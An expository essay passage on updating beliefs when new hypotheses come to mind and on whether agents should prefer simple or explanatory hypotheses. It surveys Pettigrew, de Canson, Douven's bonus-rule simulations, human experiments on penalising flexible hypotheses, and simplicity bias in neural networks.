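Many scientific theories are more like the explanation "they are just friends", because they make definite predictions only when combined with further assumptions. Even a ranking of such theories is provisional, since a new idea can reverse the order of two old explanations without any new observation, and the idea need not be true to do so.

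### What the arguments for updating support

There are well-known arguments that an agent should use Bayes' theorem to respond to new evidence. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, adapts six of them to awareness growth. Three appeal to practical gains and losses and three to accuracy. Although all six support the same rule for new evidence, the adapted versions do not all support a single rule for awareness growth.

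According to two of the arguments, an agent should choose the plan for updating that it expects to work best. But an agent can't plan for each new idea it might have, because listing the ideas would mean having them already. It also has no probabilities for the ways its awareness might grow, so it can't calculate which plan is best. These arguments are therefore consistent with any response to a new idea.

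Another two, including one based on sure losses, require the agent's present probability to be an average of the probabilities it might move to. This requirement rules out very little. An agent that gives a claim a 50% probability may raise it to 90% after one discovery, as long as another possible discovery would have lowered it to 10%.

According to the last two arguments, the agent should adopt whatever probabilities look best when judged by its old ones. In refinement, this means keeping the old probabilities unchanged. In expansion, the arguments give no guidance, because the old probabilities don't cover all the possibilities.

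Pettigrew thinks the requirement to keep the old probabilities is too strict even for refinement. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give probability one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, as you would have if you had known about them all along. The probability of "liberal" then rises from one third to one half, and its ratio to that of "conservative" changes from 1:1 to 2:1.

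This relies on equal priors, whose results depend on how the agent divides the possibilities. Someone who distrusts equal priors could instead leave "liberal" at one third and give each kind of liberal one sixth. But Pettigrew needs to claim only that the first response is rationally permissible, and it is hard to identify a mistake in it.

He argues that your priors have authority only while you continue to see the world through them. A new possibility can make you realise that you would have chosen different priors had you known of it earlier, and then you don't have to defer to the old ones. In his view, no rule determines when this should happen. The effect is usually limited to related opinions, so a new idea about Jan's politics won't change your opinion about how many white rhinos are left.

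Pettigrew thinks you may have to change your probabilities in one kind of case. Suppose you now realise that Jan could also be a leftist. If you still give a probability of one third to each of the original positions, you would pay £1 for each of three bets: one that pays £3 if Jan is a liberal, one that pays £3 if Jan is a centrist, and one that pays £3 if Jan is a conservative. If one of those is true, you break even. If Jan is a leftist, you lose £3. You can't gain, so you have a reason to move some probability to the new possibility. The argument doesn't determine how much to move or where to take it from.

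On Pettigrew's account, both the absolute probabilities and the ranking depend on priors that the agent may give up. Two agents who have the same evidence and think of the same new theory can rationally end up with different rankings, even if they agreed beforehand.

### New awareness as finer distinctions

Most of these writers treat the catch-all as defective. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of its probability, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can grasp it, because that seems to require some idea of all the possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson argues that the catch-all is an ordinary proposition and that orthodox Bayesians don't need to add anything to their theory.

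In her main example, somebody who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it contains a novel or poems. Orthodox Bayesians require an agent that has an opinion about a proposition to have one about its negation too, so the recipient must have some probability for "neither a novel nor poems". This proposition is the catch-all, and it belongs on the list whether or not the recipient ever thinks of anything new.

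When the agent learns about short stories, it divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". This is the same kind of change as learning that poems can be in verse or prose. De Canson calls this the refinement view, on which growing awareness makes an agent better at telling possibilities apart but leaves the whole space of possibilities the same.

De Canson also argues that people can have grounds for assigning a probability to the catch-all. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to think that the book is probably neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may have good reason to expect that nobody has yet formulated the true theory, which is close to Stanford's historical argument. Named hypotheses can be just as hard to assess as the catch-all. For example, a person with no training in physics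 may know two theories only by name.

This is a good reply to the claim that the catch-all can never be estimated. It also makes absolute confidence possible again, because the agent may be able to estimate from the record of similar theories how likely the truth is to be among those named. If that chance is 90%, A's 76.9% share from before anyone proposed C becomes a probability of about 69%, and the agent can reasonably believe A.

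However, the reply doesn't fully solve Shimony's problem. A record of past failures may support a probability for the catch-all, but the agent can't learn from it what the unknown theories predict about a new experiment. The agent still has no value for x, so it can't calculate how the result should change its confidence. It could consult the record again, but the record may contain few cases with a similar result.

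The refinement view also leaves the dispute about ratios open, because it describes which possibilities the agent distinguishes, not how probable each should be. It doesn't cover an agent that wrongly thinks its list is complete, either. Someone convinced that every book must be a novel or poems has no "neither" category to divide. De Canson replies that this person has made a mistake about what is possible, and that orthodox Bayesianism has always had trouble with such mistakes, since it requires agents to recognise every necessary truth. That is correct, but scientists who overlook an alternative sometimes think they have ruled out everything else.

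## What experiments show about preferring simple or explanatory hypotheses

None of the arguments so far shows that every agent must prefer simple or explanatory hypotheses. But researchers can test how well agents with this preference do, and whether people and machines already have it.

### Bonus rules against Bayes' rule

In van Fraassen's sure-loss argument, Peter gave a bonus to the bias that best explained a run of aces. Igor Douven has used computer simulations to study rules of this kind. In one version, an agent that observes E gives each hypothesis H the new probability

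(P(H) × P(E | H) + b) / S

Here b is a fixed bonus, such as 0.1, if H is the best explanation of the evidence so far, and zero otherwise. Dividing by S, the sum of the numerators for all the hypotheses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. As Douven notes, the bonus makes the other hypotheses less probable than Bayes' rule prescribes.

In a typical simulation, two agents estimate a coin's bias, one using Bayes' rule and the other a bonus rule. Speed is how soon an agent assigns a high probability to the true bias. Accuracy is how close its probabilities are to the truth, which we can measure with a squared penalty.

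Suppose both agents know that a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but not which side. After two heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives "favours heads" a probability of 94.1%, and a bonus of 0.1 per toss raises this to 95.8%. If the standard is 95%, the bonus agent reaches it after two matching tosses, while the Bayesian needs a third. But the bonus agent also reaches 95% for the wrong side after two tosses if both land on the side the coin doesn't favour.

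The table shows what happens after two tosses if the coin is more or less lopsided than the agents assume. The penalty is the squared distance between 1 and the probability given to the true side, and neither hypothesis gets a bonus when the tosses are tied.

| How often the favoured side really comes up | Bonus agent over 95% sure of the right side | Bonus agent over 95% sure of the wrong side | Average penalty, Bayes' rule | Average penalty, bonus rule |
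|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| 60% | 36% | 16% | 0.263 | 0.269 |

When the coin behaves as the agents assume, Bayes' rule has the lower penalty. More generally, if an agent's priors and likelihoods match the environment, no other rule has a lower average squared penalty. A bonus rule can do better on this measure only if the environment differs from what the agent assumes, as in the top row, where jumping to conclusions lowers the penalty.

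Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, noted that the bonus rule and Bayes' rule each have strengths and weaknesses when agents reason alone. They compared the rules in a variant of the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which agents learn from the world and also repeatedly average their opinions with those of others whose views are close to their own. In this model, the bonus rule beat Bayes' rule on every criterion the researchers considered desirable.

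Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, call this evidence compelling, but the averaging may explain part of the result. Suppose two Bayesians each toss the lopsided coin twice, and both see two heads. Each is then 94.1% sure that it favours heads. Averaging their opinions leaves them at 94.1%, although the four heads together justify 99.6%. Averaging makes these agents too cautious, and a bonus partly corrects for that. An agent that treated the other's opinion as further evidence could reach 99.6% by Bayes' rule alone.

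Other simulations use different conditions. Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, study agents that are only partly certain which side the coin landed on, and *An evaluation of probabilistic approaches to inference to the best explanation* includes cases with an unknown catch-all hypothesis. In a 2018 paper quoted in a course handout by Makovec (2021), Douven concludes only that some versions of IBE are faster and more accurate than Bayes' rule in "certain kinds of updating contexts".

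Douven considers it an advantage that an agent can adjust the bonus to suit its context. But to choose the right bonus, the agent has to know something about the environment, and it could often put that knowledge into its likelihoods instead. In the top row of the table, a Bayesian who knew that the favoured side comes up 95% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.026, lower than either agent's. Bonus rules may still be useful to agents that can't easily work out better likelihoods.

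### Whether people penalise flexible hypotheses

Bayes' theorem already penalises a hypothesis that could have fitted almost any data, as Henderson argued. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) tested whether people also penalise such hypotheses.

In their first experiment, 178 online participants imagined studying two equally common, frog-like species on another planet, "velmos" and "zorgits". Half of velmos have no red spots, a quarter have one and a quarter have two. Depending on their group, participants read that zorgits always have two spots, have between one and four, or have between one and 100, with each number equally likely. Young animals of both species inherit their mother's number of spots. Participants then learned of a mother and two babies, each with two spots, and rated which species better explained the spots, from 1 (velmos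 much better) to 6 (zorgits much better).

| Spots on a zorgit | Likelihood if zorgits | Likelihood if velmos | Odds of velmos to zorgits | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two | 100% | 25% | 1 to 4 | 4.62 |
| One to four | 25% | 25% | 1 to 1 | 3.95 |
| One to 100 | 1% | 25% | 25 to 1 | 2.55 |

People favoured the zorgit hypothesis less as it became more flexible, as Bayes' theorem requires. The range of spots accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Whether people were asked which hypothesis was more likely or which was the better explanation made no significant difference. Only 11 people mentioned anything like flexibility when they explained their choice, so most seem to have penalised flexibility without describing it.

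The ratings don't show whether the penalty was the right size. With even odds, the average rating was slightly on the zorgit side of the midpoint, 3.5. With odds of 25 to 1, it was between "slightly" and "moderately" in favour of velmos.

The likelihoods in this experiment are easy to calculate, so participants might simply have calculated them. The second experiment, with 180 people, used likelihoods that are much harder to calculate. In the story, children take 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles at random from one of two pumpkins. Mrs Miller's pumpkin always holds 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 of Skittles. Mr Miller's holds 100 of each in one version of the story. In the other two versions, a computer picks both numbers at random, from 91 to 100 in one and from 1 to 100 in the other.

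If the computer picked 99 twice, Mr Miller's pumpkin would explain the children's haul perfectly, so someone who judged each hypothesis only by its best case would prefer his pumpkin in both random versions. But most other picks make the haul impossible. By direct calculation, the probability of the haul given Mr Miller's pumpkin is about 50% in the fixed version, 2.5% with the narrow range and 0.025% with the wide range. Given Mrs Miller's pumpkin, it is roughly 3%. People's ratings again changed with the range, though the effect was somewhat smaller than in the first experiment.

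Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured the size of the penalty for complexity. They showed 202 participants ten dots on a screen, told them the dots were seeds from a flower growing somewhere in one of two flower beds, and asked them which bed it was in. The beds had different shapes, and each of four groups of about 50 people saw shapes that tested a different kind of complexity.

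Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a line one unit long, and seeds scatter with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction. The average position of the ten seeds is halfway between the point and the middle of the line, so the best position on the line fits the seeds as well as the point does. But the flower could have grown anywhere along the line, and positions near the ends fit worse. Averaging the fit over all positions on the line gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the point.

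Piasini and colleagues compared each penalty people applied with the one that Bayes' theorem prescribes. A sensitivity of 0 means no penalty, and 1 means the Bayesian penalty.

| Kind of complexity | What receives the penalty | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | More adjustable parameters, as with a line compared with a point | 4.66 |
| Boundary | A best fit at the edge of the shape | 1.12 |
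| Volume | More distinguishable sources within the shape | 0.23 |
| Robustness | The curvature of the shape near the best fit | 2.21 |

People responded to all four kinds of complexity, but only their boundary penalty was close to the Bayesian one. They penalised extra dimensions more than four times as heavily as the Bayesian penalty does, and hardly penalised volume. They are unlikely to have learned the preference during the task, because penalising complexity correctly would have gained them only about five extra correct answers in the whole experiment, and they received feedback only after every 100 choices. People also kept the preference when it led to worse choices, whereas certain neural networks did not.

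People don't always prefer simple explanations. *Cognition as Sense-Making* (Johnson, 2017) argues that people have some rules of thumb that favour simple explanations and others that favour complex ones, and that context affects the balance between them.

In both studies, the experimenters decided which hypotheses were available and how probable each version of each hypothesis was. Given those choices, the penalty for flexibility follows from Bayes' theorem and is the same for everyone. The penalty doesn't help with the ten zeros, because "ten zeros, then ones" has no adjustable number to penalise. Even the flexible hypothesis "n zeros, then ones", with n equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, gives ten zeros a probability of 91%.

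### Simplicity in neural networks

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than there are training examples, which means many settings of the parameters fit the examples perfectly but give different answers on new cases. Trained networks still tend to do well on new cases, and researchers want to know why.

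*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which in this case turn a row of seven binary digits into a single 0 or 1. There are 128 possible rows, so we can write each function as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The paper measured a function's simplicity by the Lempel-Ziv complexity of its string, which is low when the string keeps repeating earlier patterns.

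They first set the parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Earlier work on such networks had found that the probability of a function f with complexity K(f) roughly obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

where a and b are the same for every function. This distribution acts as a prior, since it describes what the network tends to compute before it sees any data.

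To test whether the bias helps, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength by drawing the parameters from a narrower or a wider bell curve. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 rows until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. A learner that picked at random from the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the 64 training examples did no better than guessing. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weaker bias when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

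Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally probable. If each bit lowers the probability by only 43%, the functions at one level are together about a million times as probable as those 100 bits simpler. In the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) conclude that the bias in successful networks "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

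In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. The random learner made more errors as they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, because more wrong functions fitted the examples. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it rarely chose the more complex functions.

Networks with a weaker bias also made more errors on images, both handwritten digits and small photographs. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels on the digits made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of the stronger bias.

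Few of the possible targets are simple. Whatever language we use, fewer than one in a million of the 2¹²⁸ functions can have a description shorter than 108 bits. The networks therefore do well on a tiny minority of functions and no better than chance on average over all of them, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. Their success depends on most of the targets people care about being in that minority.

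### Whether the networks share a universal simplicity

Mingard and colleagues compare this bias with Solomonoff's prior, and treat Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute.

Sterkenburg finds the comparison unhelpful. He sees the preference for simplicity as one particular inductive bias, which resembles the prior behind one popular type of compression program and happens to suit many real data sets. Calling it an approximation to universal simplicity adds nothing, since any computable learner favours whatever is short in some code. It is more useful to ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

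Other measures of complexity give similar results, including the number of operations needed to write a function as a logical formula, so the bias Mingard and colleagues report is unlikely to be an artefact of one compression program. But this doesn't make the bias universal. A device that flipped the network's output on 64 randomly chosen rows, like the one that turned machine U into machine V, would make the network favour functions that look complex by all these measures. The altered network would learn as many targets as the original, which is more useful only because people rarely need to learn the functions the altered network favours. Bennett's arithmetic experiment, in which the shortest formula did worse than the weakest, also shows how much the results depend on the measure and the task.

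*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) extends the criticism to a whole family of explanations. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation depends on how many rules the set contains, not on which rules they are, so a thousand intricate rules get the same guarantee as a thousand short ones. Large networks don't qualify for this guarantee because they can fit almost anything. Experiments in 2017 found that networks that classify photographs well can also memorise the same photographs with random labels.

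Many researchers therefore say that networks do well because they choose a simple function from a vast set. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to its success on new cases. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method. Their argument seems right, although the assumption may well be true of these data.

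A related dispute concerns "Occam algorithms", which learn by looking for a fairly simple hypothesis that fits the examples. Computer scientists proved in 1987 that such algorithms learn reliably from a manageable number of examples. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann objected that the proof relies only on limiting the number of hypotheses. He argued that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considered an equally small number of very complex hypotheses would do just as well.

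Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, answer that this algorithm isn't well defined, since a list of hypotheses may have no most complex member. They add that a small set is useful only if it contains the target or something close to it. A learner that starts with the simplest hypotheses and gradually allows more complex ones will eventually reach the target without knowing anything about it in advance. A learner with some other small set needs a reason to think the target is in it. Louis also co-wrote the neural-network study.

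This is a good practical defence of starting with simple hypotheses. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other numbering with a lowest value could replace length, and a learner that works through any complete list will also reach the target eventually. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. For them, the open question is why the data people care about are so simple.

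### From tested environments to a general rule

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers to that question. One is that the world itself is simple, which would be a very strong claim. Another is that people make data simple by the way they sort, measure and label it. This may partly explain the simplicity of a tidy collection of labelled photographs, but it is less plausible for ordinary text gathered from the internet.

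A more modest answer is that a preference for simplicity suits some subjects and not others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who attribute the success of neural networks on photographs to particular statistical patterns in images. They also cite a finding that a standard type of network has a bias that is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for learning from tables of data.

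An experiment with simulations, people or networks can show that a preference for simple or explanatory hypotheses works well in a certain environment, and sometimes why. An agent who concludes that the preference is right in general must assume that untested environments resemble the tested ones, which is itself an induction.

Hume's circularity objection applies here too, so the past success of simple hypotheses can't justify the assumption. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that appealing to that success "only begs the question".

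An engineer who trains a network on new photographs needs only the narrower assumption that they resemble the old ones in the relevant ways, and can test this on a sample before relying on the network. The test can reveal a bias that is already failing, but it can't rule out a change in later photographs.
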